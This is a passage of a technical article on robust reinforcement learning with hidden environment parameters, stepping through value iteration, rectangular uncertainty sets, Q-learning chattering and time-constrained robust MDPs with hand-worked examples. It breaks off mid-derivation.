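# Robust policies when the environment parameter is hidden: partially observable Markov games and the loss of convergence guarantees

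## Markov games, hidden parameters and what value iteration guarantees

An agent that acts over many steps relies on a model of how its environment responds to its actions, and that model is usually slightly wrong. Research on robust decision-making looks for policies that guarantee a minimum level of performance for any true response within stated limits. The standard method is to imagine an adversary (some authors say "nature") who picks the response within those limits that hurts the agent most.

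A pole is hinged to a cart. The agent pushes the cart left or right and earns a reward for every moment the pole stays up. An adversary sets the mass of the pole, say anywhere between one and ten kilograms. The mass is an environment parameter, written ψ, which is a quantity that fixes how the environment responds to actions. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) includes this inverted pendulum among six simulated machines for testing robust agents. Its pendulum agent receives four numbers at each step, all positions and velocities, so it does not observe the mass.

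If the agent could observe the mass, it would be playing a two-player game of the kind Lloyd Shapley described in 1953, and value iteration, a simple repeated computation, would solve it. When the mass is hidden, parts of that theory no longer apply, for different reasons.

### Discounting and the contraction

Leave the adversary out for the moment. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, and the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of that move. (A real pendulum has continuous positions, so picture them cut into a fine grid.) A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A history-dependent policy may use every past state and action, while a stationary policy uses only what the agent observes now and never changes with time. The agent wants a high discounted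 return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1,$$

where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

The Bellman operator $T$ takes any guess $v$ at the value of each state and improves it by looking one step ahead:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\,].$$

Value iteration is the repetition of this step, $v_{k+1}=Tv_k$. To see why it settles down, take two guesses $u$ and $v$ and write $\|u-v\|$ for the largest gap between them at any state. The rewards cancel and the probabilities sum to one, so

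$$|(Tu)(s)-(Tv)(s)|\;\le\;\max_a\,\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,|u(s')-v(s')|\;\le\;\gamma\|u-v\|.$$

Each application multiplies the gap by at most γ. Such an operator is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point, $v^*$. Applying it repeatedly converges to $v^*$ from any starting guess, and after $k$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes at most 44 rounds when γ = 0.9 and at most 459 when γ = 0.99.

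The fixed point $v^*$ is also the best value that any policy can achieve. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a short proof. A stationary policy achieves $v^*$ if, in every state, it chooses an action that attains the maximum when $v=v^*$. No policy can do better, even if it uses the full history. After any history that ends in $s$, following such a policy for one step and then receiving a final reward of $v^*$ at the next state is worth at most $v^*(s)$. Repeating the argument moves the final reward further into the future, where discounting makes it negligible, so the policy achieves at most $v^*(s)$. Memory doesn't help here because the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future, which is no longer true when a parameter is hidden.

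### From an unknown model to a game

A robust MDP replaces the single model $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the collection of transition models from which the adversary may choose. For the pendulum, $\mathcal{P}$ contains one model $P_\psi$ for each permitted mass. The worst-case value of a policy is its return against the most harmful member of the set, and the agent solves

$$\sup_{\pi}\;\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

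The one-step update acquires a second player. The agent picks a distribution over actions, and the adversary answers with a model:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\,].$$

This operator contracts for the same reason as before. Swapping $u$ for $v$ changes the sum by at most $\gamma\|u-v\|$ for every pair of choices, so it changes the max–min by at most that much. Grand-Clément points out that this argument does not depend on the shape of $\mathcal{P}$. Value iteration on a robust MDP therefore always converges, but it remains open whether the limit is the worst-case value the agent wanted.

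The max–min form suggests a zero-sum Markov game, also called a stochastic game, in which the agent picks an action $a$ and the adversary picks an action $b$ at every step. The two actions determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state, and whatever one player gains the other loses. A robust MDP is such a game when the adversary's action is the choice of transition probabilities out of the current state or, for the pendulum, the mass. The robust Bellman operator is then the same as Shapley's operator. Satia and Lave noticed the connection in 1973, in the first paper on robust MDPs.

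A robust MDP differs from a Markov game in two ways. Both players in a Markov game may change their behaviour as play goes on, whereas the adversary in a robust MDP usually commits to one model at the outset. Each player in a Markov game also remembers the opponent's earlier moves, but the agent in a robust MDP remembers only states and its own actions. The pendulum agent, for example, does not observe which mass was in force at the previous step. Grand-Clément shows that neither difference matters when the return is discounted and the uncertainty set is rectangular, because both sides then have optimal strategies that do not depend on the past.

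### What the adversary may choose, and when

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the adversary's choice at one state does not restrict its choice at another. Formally, $\mathcal{P}$ is s-rectangular if it is a product $\times_s\mathcal{P}_s$ of separate sets, one for each state. It is sa-rectangular, a stronger condition, if it is a product over state–action pairs. The pendulum's uncertainty set is neither, because the pole has the same mass whether it is upright or leaning. A rectangular adversary could make the pole light in one position and heavy in the next. Zouitine and colleagues' parameter sets for simulated machines are also non-rectangular. In one of them, the torso mass of a humanoid robot ranges from 0.1 to 16.

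Rectangularity matters because the robust update minimises separately at each state. If $\mathcal{P}$ is a product set, the adversary can combine these separate choices into one permitted model. Otherwise, the combined model may lie outside $\mathcal{P}$, and the update then lowers the agent's value to account for a model the adversary cannot choose.

Uncertainty is static if the adversary chooses the parameter once, like a payload bolted to the pole before the run, and dynamic if the adversary may choose again at every step. The time-constrained robust MDP, discussed with the simulated robots, lies between the two because the parameter may drift, but only slowly. An example from Grand-Clément shows why the difference can matter. There are two states, A and B, and the agent earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. One model sends everything to A, the other sends everything to B, and the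 adversary may also mix the two. No fixed choice reduces the return to zero, but alternating between the models does, because the state then changes at every step. If the set were rectangular, it would also contain a single model that sends A to B and B to A, so a static adversary could reduce the return to zero too. This is the intuition behind a result in *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) that, for compact, convex, s-rectangular sets and discounted returns, the agent can guarantee the same value against static and dynamic adversaries.

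The model must also specify the order of play. The adversary might set the mass before it sees the pole's position or the push, after it sees the position but before the push, or after it sees both. The later it moves, the more power it has. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, γ = 1/2 and the agent wants to leave a single state. One action tries an exit worth 1 in total, the other tries an exit worth 2, and staying earns nothing. The adversary sets a number $p$; the first exit works with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. If the adversary must set $p$ before seeing the action, the agent does best to try the first exit with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73, which guarantees it roughly 0.85. If the adversary sees the action first, it can block the chosen exit every time, so randomising does not help and the agent gets 0.

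### When both players see the parameter

Suppose now that the agent can observe the mass, so the state becomes $x=(s,\psi)$. At each step both players see $x$, the agent chooses a push, and the adversary chooses the next mass from a finite list. This is a Markov game with finitely many states and actions. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) summarise the standard theory for such games in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*. The theory gives three guarantees for any γ below 1.

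- A value exists. Writing σ for the adversary's policy, $\max_\pi\min_\sigma v^{\pi,\sigma}(x)=\min_\sigma\max_\pi v^{\pi,\sigma}(x)=v^*(x)$, so it makes no difference which player has to announce its policy first.
- A stationary policy attains that value. The agent may have to randomise, but it needs to look only at the current state and parameter, and neither player gains anything by remembering the past.
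- Value iteration converges to $v^*$ from any starting guess, with the error shrinking by the factor γ in each round.

If one more update changes no entry by more than δ, the policies that the players read off from the current estimate are within $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of equilibrium, which gives a usable stopping rule. If the mass is both visible and static, the problem is hardly a game, because the agent can solve one ordinary MDP for each mass in advance and look up the answer.

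These guarantees apply to value iteration, which can be slow, but not to every faster method. In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a faster algorithm that can loop forever among poor policies. Filar and Tolwinski published a modified version in 1991 with a proof of convergence. Badger and colleagues show that the proof is wrong and that the modified algorithm can also loop, or stop at an arbitrarily bad policy, even in small games. Their method adds a correction step and does converge. These failures occur in games where nothing is hidden, so looping alone does not show that a fixed point is missing.

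### Hiding the parameter from the agent

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent's observations do not reveal the full state. An MDP with an unknown parameter becomes a POMDP when the parameter is folded into the state, as before, so that the state is $(s,\psi)$ and the observation is $s$ alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) identifies this with a construction that John Harsanyi introduced for games of incomplete information, in which a chance move at the start draws whatever the players do not know.

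As long as chance does the drawing, with known odds, the agent can keep a belief, meaning a probability distribution over what is hidden. After each step it applies Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\psi)\;\propto\;b_t(\psi)\,P_\psi(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

Suppose the pole is equally likely to be light or heavy, and a push makes it swing sharply with probability 0.8 if it is light and 0.2 if it is heavy. After one sharp swing, the agent believes the pole is light with probability 0.8.

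The pair $(s,b)$ of state and belief then serves as the state of an ordinary MDP, called the belief MDP, because the agent always knows the pair, and the current pair and action determine the probabilities of the next pair. The belief MDP has infinitely many states, but the contraction argument still holds with $(s,b)$ in place of $s$, so value iteration still has a unique fixed point, and some policy that is stationary in $(s,b)$ is optimal. In terms of $s$ alone, the same policy is history-dependent, because the belief summarizes the past.

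Put the adversary back and the model becomes a partially observable Markov game, a Markov game in which at least one player does not see the full state. The pendulum with a hidden mass is a one-sided game: the adversary sees everything and only the agent is uninformed. Even against an adversary without memory, who sets the next mass $\psi'$ with probability $\sigma(\psi'|\psi,s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, the correct update is now

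$$b_{t+1}(\psi')\;\propto\;\sum_\psi b_t(\psi)\,P_\psi(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\sigma(\psi'|\psi,s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The formula depends on the adversary's strategy σ, which the agent does not know. After the same sharp swing, the correct probability that the next pole is light varies with σ. It was 0.8 in the earlier calculation, but it is 0.2 if the adversary swaps the two poles after every step, and about 0.31 if the adversary never swaps them but picked the light pole at the start with probability 0.1 rather than 0.5.

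The agent cannot solve this problem by guessing σ, because its best policy depends on its beliefs, its beliefs depend on σ, and the most harmful σ depends on its policy. If the agent optimises against a guess, the adversary can exploit the resulting policy by choosing a different σ. Garrido-Merchán gives the general condition that treating another player as part of the environment is correct as long as that player's strategy stays fixed. In a case from Grand-Clément, this condition holds for the adversary, which knows the agent's fixed stationary policy but must choose before it learns the current state. The adversary then faces a one-player problem over beliefs, the operator contracts, and a strategy that depends only on the belief is optimal for it. The agent with the hidden mass cannot treat σ as fixed and known in the same way.

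### Three different failures

Hidden parameters can cause value iteration to fail in three ways, which can occur separately and call for different remedies.

One fault is that no stationary policy is optimal. The pendulum agent can learn a good deal about a fixed mass from a few pushes, but a policy that depends only on the current position cannot use that information. Grand-Clément proves that an optimal policy exists for any uncertainty set if the agent may use its history, and that this policy can be strictly better than every stationary one. So the worst-case value is well defined, but policies without memory cannot reach it. For any tolerance, there is a time after which the agent can stop remembering and lose no more than that tolerance, because discounting makes the remaining return small. The same fault occurs in an ordinary POMDP, which has no adversary, and value iteration over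 beliefs handles it there.

A different fault is that an algorithm working only from observations may have no fixed point to find. Suppose it stores one number $v(s)$ per observation. Let $w(\psi|s)$ be how often each mass is in force when the agent observes $s$. The update that the algorithm in effect performs is

$$v(s)\;\leftarrow\;\max_a\sum_\psi w(\psi|s)\sum_{s'}P_\psi(s'|s,a)\,[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\,].$$

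With $w$ held constant, this is a contraction. But $w$ depends on how both players behave, and the agent's behaviour depends on $v$. When a tiny change in $v$ switches the agent from pushing left to pushing right, the mix of masses behind each observation can jump, and the right-hand side jumps with it. This can happen however close the old and new estimates are, so the bound $\gamma\|u-v\|$ no longer holds. The update may have no fixed point, or several, and the contraction argument no longer rules out endless cycling. More computation does not help; the algorithm has to store values for something more informative than the current observation, such as histories or beliefs.

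The last fault is easy to miss because everything appears to work: value iteration converges, but to the value of a different game. This is what happens to the robust Bellman operator when the set is not rectangular. An example adapted from Grand-Clément needs only one decision. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the adversary has picked a single number $p$ between 0 and 1 that governs both. In the first state the agent's best action earns $1-p$ on average. In the second it can take 0 for certain or a gamble worth $2p-1$. The robust update treats each state by itself. It sets $p=1$ in the first state, where the agent gets 0, and $p=0$ in the second, where the gamble would lose 1, so the agent declines and gets 0 again. The fixed point is 0 everywhere. Yet no adversary can have $p=1$ and $p=0$ at once. An agent that takes the gamble half the time earns, on average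 over the two starts,

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-p)+\tfrac12(2p-1)\big]=\tfrac14$$

whatever $p$ is.

Grand-Clément shows that 0 is the value of a game in which the adversary sees the current state and chooses afresh at every step from the smallest s-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{P}$. This adversary can do everything the real one can and more, so the fixed point never exceeds what the agent can guarantee against the real one. However, the policy that comes with the fixed point can be worse than necessary. Here the agent always declines the gamble, which guarantees it exactly 0 when it could have guaranteed a quarter. Memory would not have helped, since there is only one decision, and neither would more rounds of value iteration, which reached its fixed point in the first round.

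## A two-environment example worked by hand

A game with one visible state and two actions, L and R, is enough to separate most of these effects. If ψ = 1, L gives a reward of 1 and R gives 0. If ψ = 2, the rewards are swapped. With γ = 0.9, an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step would have a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent sees its reward after each action and can infer from it the value of ψ at that step.

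### What the agent can guarantee

If the agent sees ψ, it picks the paying action every time and earns 10.

Suppose ψ is hidden and the adversary fixes it permanently before play begins. The agent can choose its first action by tossing a fair coin, then keep that action if it yields a reward and switch to the other if it does not. Whichever ψ the adversary picked, the agent's expected reward is ½ at the first step and 1 at every later step. Its expected discounted return is therefore ½ + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5.

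No policy can guarantee more than 9.5. Let $p$ be the probability that a policy opens with L. Even if the policy makes no mistakes after the first move, it earns at most $p+9$ when ψ = 1 and at most $(1-p)+9$ when ψ = 2. These two bounds average 9.5, so the smaller is at most 9.5.

A stationary policy must play L with the same probability $p$ at every step, because the visible state never changes. It earns $10p$ if ψ = 1 and $10(1-p)$ if ψ = 2, so its best guarantee is 5, at $p=\tfrac12$. The stationary agent also observes its rewards, but its policy cannot depend on them. It therefore guarantees 4.5 less than the agent with memory, and it could close that gap by remembering only which action to play next.

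Now suppose the adversary can choose ψ again at every step, before the agent acts. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, every policy earns ½ per step on average, even one with memory, because past rewards carry no information about the next ψ. The agent can guarantee an average of ½ per step by tossing a fair coin to choose its action, so the value is 5. If the adversary instead chooses ψ after seeing the action, it can always make the reward 0, so the value is 0.

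The drop from 9.5 to 5 is consistent with the theorem of Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille on static and dynamic adversaries, because a set of two environments is not convex. If the adversary could fix a blend of the two, in which each action is rewarded with probability ½, the agent could learn nothing from the rewards and the static value would also be 5. When the state includes the last reward so that the agent can remember it, the set is also not rectangular, because the same ψ applies after a win and after a loss.

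### What value iteration finds

Value iteration on the visible state stores a single number $v$. If the adversary chooses before the action, the robust update is

$$v\;\leftarrow\;\max_p\,\min\{p,\,1-p\}+0.9\,v\;=\;0.5+0.9\,v.$$

Starting from 0, the estimates run 0.5, 0.95, 1.355 and so on, converging to 5. If the adversary chooses after the action, the update is $v\leftarrow 0.9\,v$, which converges to 0 from any starting guess. Both updates are contractions, but neither limit is 9.5. The term $0.9\,v$ values the next step as if the agent had learned nothing and the adversary could choose again. So 5 and 0 are the correct values for the games in which ψ can change at every step.

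Two numbers are enough to repair this. Let $v_0$ be the value before the agent has seen any reward and $v_1$ the value afterwards, when it knows ψ. Then

$$v_1\leftarrow 1+0.9\,v_1,\qquad v_0\leftarrow \max_p\,\min\{p,\,1-p\}+0.9\,v_1,$$

and repeating these updates gives $v_1=10$ and $v_0=9.5$. (A small linear program gives the same answer, by a method that extends to any finite list of models.)

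### A cycle of best responses

Many training methods improve the agent against the current adversary, then the adversary against the current agent, and repeat, without computing a max–min. Suppose the agent is greedy, meaning it always switches to the single action with the highest return against the current ψ. It starts with L. The adversary replies with ψ = 2, the agent moves to R, the adversary moves to ψ = 1, and the agent goes back to L. This cycle repeats forever, with a return of 0 after each of the adversary's moves and 10 after each of the agent's.

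The cycle disappears if the policy may depend on ψ, because the learner then keeps a separate action for each value. Suppose it starts with L for both. The adversary sets ψ = 2, and the learner changes its action for that value to R. When the adversary goes back to ψ = 1, the learner still plays L, which is the right action there. The policy now gets a reward of 10 for either value of ψ, and neither side can gain by changing. When ψ is hidden, the policy has only one action for both values, so changing it to suit one value also changes it for the other.

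Randomising or averaging can stop the cycle. Over one full round the learner plays L half the time and R half the time, and a policy that mixes the two actions in those proportions guarantees 5 and leaves the adversary nothing to exploit. But 5 is the most a stationary policy can guarantee, and the learner needs memory to do better. Memory also greatly reduces the loss from cycling. If the learner replies to ψ = 2 by playing R first and then keeping to whichever action earns a reward, it loses only one reward when the adversary next switches, and the return alternates between 10 and 9.

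### How long ψ must hold still for memory to pay

Memory adds 4.5 to the guarantee when ψ never changes and nothing when it can change at every step. To see what happens in between, suppose that each value of ψ, including the first, must stay in force for at least $k$ steps. Consider an agent that repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss. A new value of ψ costs it at most one reward, because the loss makes it switch to the action that now pays. The adversary does most harm by causing these losses as early as it can, at steps 0, $k$, $2k$ and so on. The agent therefore guarantees

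$$10-\big(1+0.9^{k}+0.9^{2k}+\dots\big)=10-\frac{1}{1-0.9^{k}},$$

which is about 8.46 for $k=10$. This holds even if the adversary sees each action before deciding whether to change ψ.

The agent can do better if ψ can change only at the known steps $k, 2k, 3k,\dots$ and the adversary moves before the action. The agent then tosses a fresh coin at the start of each block and loses half a reward per block on average, for a total of $10-\tfrac12/(1-0.9^k)$. If the adversary redraws ψ with its own coin at those steps, no policy can average more than this total, so the total is the exact value of that game.

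| Steps ψ must hold, $k$ | Repeat after a win, switch after a loss | Exact value when ψ can change only at known steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.74 | 7.37 |
| 3 | 6.31 | 8.15 |
| 5 | 7.56 | 8.78 |
| 10 | 8.46 | 9.23 |
| no change allowed | 9 | 9.5 |

The best stationary policy guarantees 5 in every row if the adversary moves before the action. The simple repeat-or-switch rule guarantees less than 5 for $k=1$ and $k=2$, where the adversary can change ψ as fast as the agent can follow, and more from $k=3$ on. For simulated robots, limits on how fast a parameter may drift restrict the adversary in the same way.

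### Stationary policies when states look alike

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example without an adversary, in which two hidden states produce the same observation. In one state, action A gives a reward of R and action B gives −R; in the other, the rewards are swapped. The rewarded action moves the agent to the other state, and the penalized action leaves it where it is.

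With payoffs of 1 and −1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that sees the state gets a return of 10. An agent that always plays the same action wins at most once and then loses at every later step, so its return is at most −8. Choosing by coin toss at every step gives an expected return of 0. Alternating A and B gives at least 8, because the agent loses at most the first step. Scaling up the payoffs widens these gaps, so requiring a policy to be deterministic, or to be stationary, can reduce its return by an arbitrarily large amount.

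Singh and colleagues also show that "optimal" loses its usual meaning. In an MDP, a single policy is best from every state. When states share an observation, there may be no stationary policy that is best for every observation or every hidden state. In the two-environment game, raising the probability of L increases the return under ψ = 1 and lowers it under ψ = 2, so someone has to decide how to weigh the two returns. Singh and colleagues recommend the average payoff per step, while a robust agent uses the worst case. They also note that in a zero-sum game the opponent's unknown action is itself a hidden state, which is why good strategies in such games are often random.

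The same paper works out what Q-learning does under these conditions. Q-learning is a standard method that learns from experience without a model. It keeps an estimate $Q(o,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ after observation $o$, and after each step, with reward $r$ and next observation $o'$, it moves that estimate a little towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(o',a')$. Suppose the agent explores with a fixed policy that tries every action. Then the estimates converge to the solution of

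$$Q(o,a)=\sum_{s}w(s|o)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o'}P(o'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(o',a')\Big],$$

where $s$ now stands for the full hidden state and $w(s|o)$ is, as before, the share of the time that it lies behind observation $o$. In an MDP the choice of exploring policy makes no difference to the limit. Here it does, because it affects $w$. The theorem also needs these shares to settle down, and an adversary that reacts to the agent can keep them moving.

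### When there is no fixed point to find

In practice, learners seldom explore with a fixed policy. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it tries another action. The shares $w$ then depend on the estimates, and the fixed point may no longer exist.

Perkins (2001), in *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Each episode starts with one choice. Action 0 leads, after an extra step, to a hidden state with a reward of 1. Action 1 leads directly to a different hidden state with a reward of −1. Both hidden states give the same observation, C. With γ = 0.9, the true values of the two actions are 0.81 and −0.9, so action 0 is clearly better.

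Suppose ε = 0.1 and the learner has settled on action 0. It reaches the good hidden state nine times in ten, so the average payoff after C is 0.8. Action 1 reaches C one step sooner, so its estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, against 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648 for action 0. The learner therefore switches to action 1. The average payoff after C is now −0.8, and the estimates become −0.72 for action 1 and −0.648 for action 0, so action 0 has the higher estimate again. Neither policy is greedy for the estimates it produces, so Q-learning cannot settle on either. The same is true of Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but updates towards the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next.

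The learner in this example fails because it looks only one step ahead, and averaging the complete returns that follow each action would fix this. Sarsa(λ) blends one-step and longer look-aheads, with λ = 1 giving the longest, and some researchers had conjectured that values of λ close enough to 1 would always avoid this failure. Perkins disproves this with a second example, in which an agent acts twice under the same observation and receives a higher reward for two different actions than for the same action twice. When the agent nearly always plays action 0, it tries action 1 mostly in mixed pairs, which have higher rewards, so it estimates a higher value for action 1 and switches. The same process then makes it switch back. For every λ, and for every small enough ε, the learner keeps switching between the best and the worst deterministic policy.

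Geoffrey Gordon described this behaviour in 1996 and called it chattering. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon (2000) proved that Sarsa with λ = 0 can chatter but cannot diverge under linear function approximation. In this setting the estimates are weighted sums of features; giving several states a single shared estimate is a special case. As long as the policy stays the same, each update pulls the weights towards that policy's fixed point. When the policy changes, so does the fixed point. There are only finitely many greedy policies, so their fixed points all lie in a bounded region, and the weights end up in a bounded region too. Q-learning can diverge with the same kind of approximation. Gordon concedes that his bound is too loose to guarantee useful estimates. *On the Chattering of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Laroche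 and Tachet des Combes, 2022) analyses a version of Sarsa that keeps its weights inside a fixed ball. It shows how quickly the weights approach a bounded region, which is much smaller than the ball if rewards are not too large.

A smoother rule for choosing actions avoids these jumps. Perkins and Pendrith (2002), in *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa*, proved that if action probabilities vary continuously with the estimates, Q-learning and Sarsa both have fixed points on observations, but they did not prove that learning reaches those points. Perkins and Precup (2002), in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, proved convergence for a method that repeatedly evaluates a policy fully with Sarsa and then updates it. They assumed that every action keeps some minimum probability and that the policy does not respond too sharply to the estimates. Under these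 conditions, the map from one policy to the next is a contraction.

Perkins's first example shows both how this works and what it costs. Replace the ε-greedy rule with softmax, which plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, so that a larger β means a sharper response. If $q$ is the current probability of action 0, the average payoff after C is $2q-1$, and the next policy plays action 0 with probability

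$$q'=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,0.09\,\beta\,(2q-1)}}.$$

The only fixed point is $q=\tfrac12$, for any β. The slope of this map is at most 0.045β in absolute value, so iterating it converges if β is below about 22. Above that, the policy moves away from ½ and ends up alternating between two values. The fixed point is also a bad policy, earning −0.045 on average when 0.81 was available. Perkins and Precup acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee the quality of the final policy. The sharpness it allows also depends on properties of the environment that the learner does not know.

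### Learning with imperfect memory

One remedy is to give the agent memory in the form of an agent state, which is any summary of the past that it can update step by step without a model, such as the last few observations or the internal state of a recurrent neural network. Even a short memory can help a lot. Perkins tested his own learning method on a small maze where the agent could sense only whether the squares to its left and right were open. With the current observation alone, all 100 runs settled on a policy worth 0.243. When the agent also remembered the previous observation, 75 runs reached 0.622 and the rest reached 0.304.

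An agent state usually contains less information than the agent's full history, so policies that are stationary in it can be suboptimal. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, propose policies that repeat a fixed schedule of $L$ rules, one for each step of a cycle. In one of their examples, the right action moves the agent along a line and gives a reward of 1, while the wrong action gives −1 and sends it back to the start. Many positions produce the same observation. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tracks its position gets a discounted return of 10, while the best deterministic stationary policy on observations gets 4.02. The best schedule of length 3 gets 7.48 and the best of length 9 gets 9.61. The best of length 4 gets only 6.18, because no schedule of length 4 can reproduce the best one of length 3.

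Q-learning with one table for each step of the cycle provably converges if the exploring policy is periodic and stays fixed. The policy it learns again depends on the exploring policy. In a six-state test with schedules of length 2, one exploring policy led to the best such schedule, worth 6.79, and two others led to policies worth 1.06 and 0.53. The proof does not cover ε-greedy learning, where the exploring policy changes with the estimates.

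Letting the policy depend on the time step would not help in the two-environment game if the agent still ignored its rewards. Suppose the agent plays L with probability $p_t$ at step $t$. For any choice of these probabilities, its returns under ψ = 1 and ψ = 2 add up to 10, so the worse of the two is at most 5. A schedule works in the example of Sinha and colleagues because the designer can anticipate how the hidden position moves, whereas an adversary can choose ψ knowing the schedule.

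Ordinary Q-learning is also weak against an adversary because it ends in a deterministic policy. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) studies a version with a regulariser, a term that in its most common form rewards the agent for keeping its actions random. The paper proves that this version converges under a fixed exploring policy, and that the resulting policy is typically random. Suppose an agent trains on the two-environment game with ψ redrawn at every step and equal to 1 in 60% of steps. Plain Q-learning on the visible state gives estimates of 6.0 for L and 5.8 for R, so the greedy policy always plays L and guarantees 0. The regularised version with β = 1 plays L with probability 0.55 and guarantees about 4.5.

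Neither version can guarantee more than 5 from the visible state alone. To do better, the agent state would have to include the last action and whether it won. If ψ changed only rarely during training, that pair would almost always identify the current ψ, and Q-learning would learn to repeat an action after a win and switch after a loss.

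## Simulated robots whose physical parameters drift unseen

Many physical parameters change, but slowly. The two-environment game captured this by making ψ hold still for $k$ steps. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, limit the size of each change instead. In their model, the TC-RMDP, ψ is a vector of numbers, such as the mass and length of a pole, and the adversary may move it by at most $L$ per step:

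$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L.$$

One example is a pendulum rod that loses mass or stretches as it wears. If $L=0$, the uncertainty is static. If $L$ is as large as the permitted range Ψ, the adversary can choose ψ afresh at every step.

### Adding ψ to the state

The drift limit makes it impossible to assign one worst-case value to each visible state, because what the adversary can do next depends on where ψ is now. A heavy pole cannot become light in one step. Zouitine and colleagues therefore add ψ to the state and let the adversary choose an increment $b$ from $B$, the ball of radius $L$ around zero. The new parameter is $\psi+b$, and the operator becomes

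$$(T_Bv)(s,\psi)=\max_{\pi(\cdot|s,\psi)}\;\min_{b\in B}\;\sum_a\pi(a|s,\psi)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_{\psi+b}(s'|s,a)\,v(s',\psi+b)\Big].$$

Their Theorem 2.1 states that this operator is a contraction. The argument is the same as for the robust update: once the policy and the increment are fixed, the same probabilities $p_{\psi+b}$ weight any two guesses $u$ and $v$. Value iteration therefore converges to $v_B^*(s,\psi)$, the best worst-case return from $s$ when the parameter was last at ψ, and a policy of the form $\pi(s,\psi)$ attains it. (Near the edge of Ψ the adversary can use only increments that keep ψ inside, which does not affect the argument.)

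The proof does not require rectangularity. Earlier, the robust update on a non-rectangular set converged to the value of the wrong game because it did not account for the link between the adversary's choices at different states. Here the state carries ψ from one step to the next, so the update accounts for that link.

### The step that fails when ψ is hidden

Suppose the agent sees only $s$ and the learner stores only $v(s)$. The update still needs a starting value of ψ, because the adversary moves from there. In effect, the learner averages over the parameter values that accompanied $s$ in its data. If $w(\psi|s)$ is again the share of each value, the update is

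$$(T_wv)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\sum_\psi w(\psi|s)\,\min_{b\in B}\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_{\psi+b}(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The proof of Theorem 2.1 relied on the same probabilities weighting both guesses. That is no longer true because, as in the earlier update on observations, the shares change with the guess. If $u$ comes with shares $w_u$ and $v$ with shares $w_v$, the best general bound of this kind is

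$$|(T_{w_u}u)(s)-(T_{w_v}v)(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\|u-v\|+\tfrac12H\sum_\psi|w_u(\psi|s)-w_v(\psi|s)|,$$

where $H$ is the largest difference that ψ can make to the one-step look-ahead. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, $H$ can be as large as 100. The bound then guarantees a contraction only if the sum over ψ is always less than 0.0002 times $\|u-v\|$. This is a demand of the same type as Perkins and Precup's condition that the policy must not respond too sharply to the estimates. Breaking it does not prove that learning fails to converge, but it removes the reason for expecting convergence.

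The update would be a contraction again if it minimised over all of Ψ instead of only the values near the current ψ, because it would no longer need a starting value of ψ. But this is the ordinary robust update, so the agent would gain nothing from the limit on drift.

A learner can still evaluate a fixed policy when the robot cannot observe ψ. Theorem 2.1 also covers the operator for any fixed policy that may use ψ, and a policy that ignores ψ is a special case. Because ψ is available in the simulator, the learner can compute the worst-case value $v_B^\pi(s,\psi)$ of a policy that depends only on $s$. Improving that policy is harder because it must use the same rule for every ψ that can occur with $s$, and the best compromise depends on the shares of those ψ values.

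Zouitine and colleagues state that, without ψ, neither an optimal stationary policy nor convergence to a fixed point is guaranteed. Their main text gives no counterexample, and neither do the appendices of the June 2024 version. A small change to the two-environment game provides one for the stationary policy. Let ψ be 1 or 2, with a drift limit below 1, so that ψ can never change. The visible state shows whether the last action won or lost, and the agent earns 1 at each step that begins in the "won" state. It starts in "lost", plays left with probability $x$ after a loss and $y$ after a win, and has γ = 0.9. Writing $d=y-x$, its returns for the two values of ψ are

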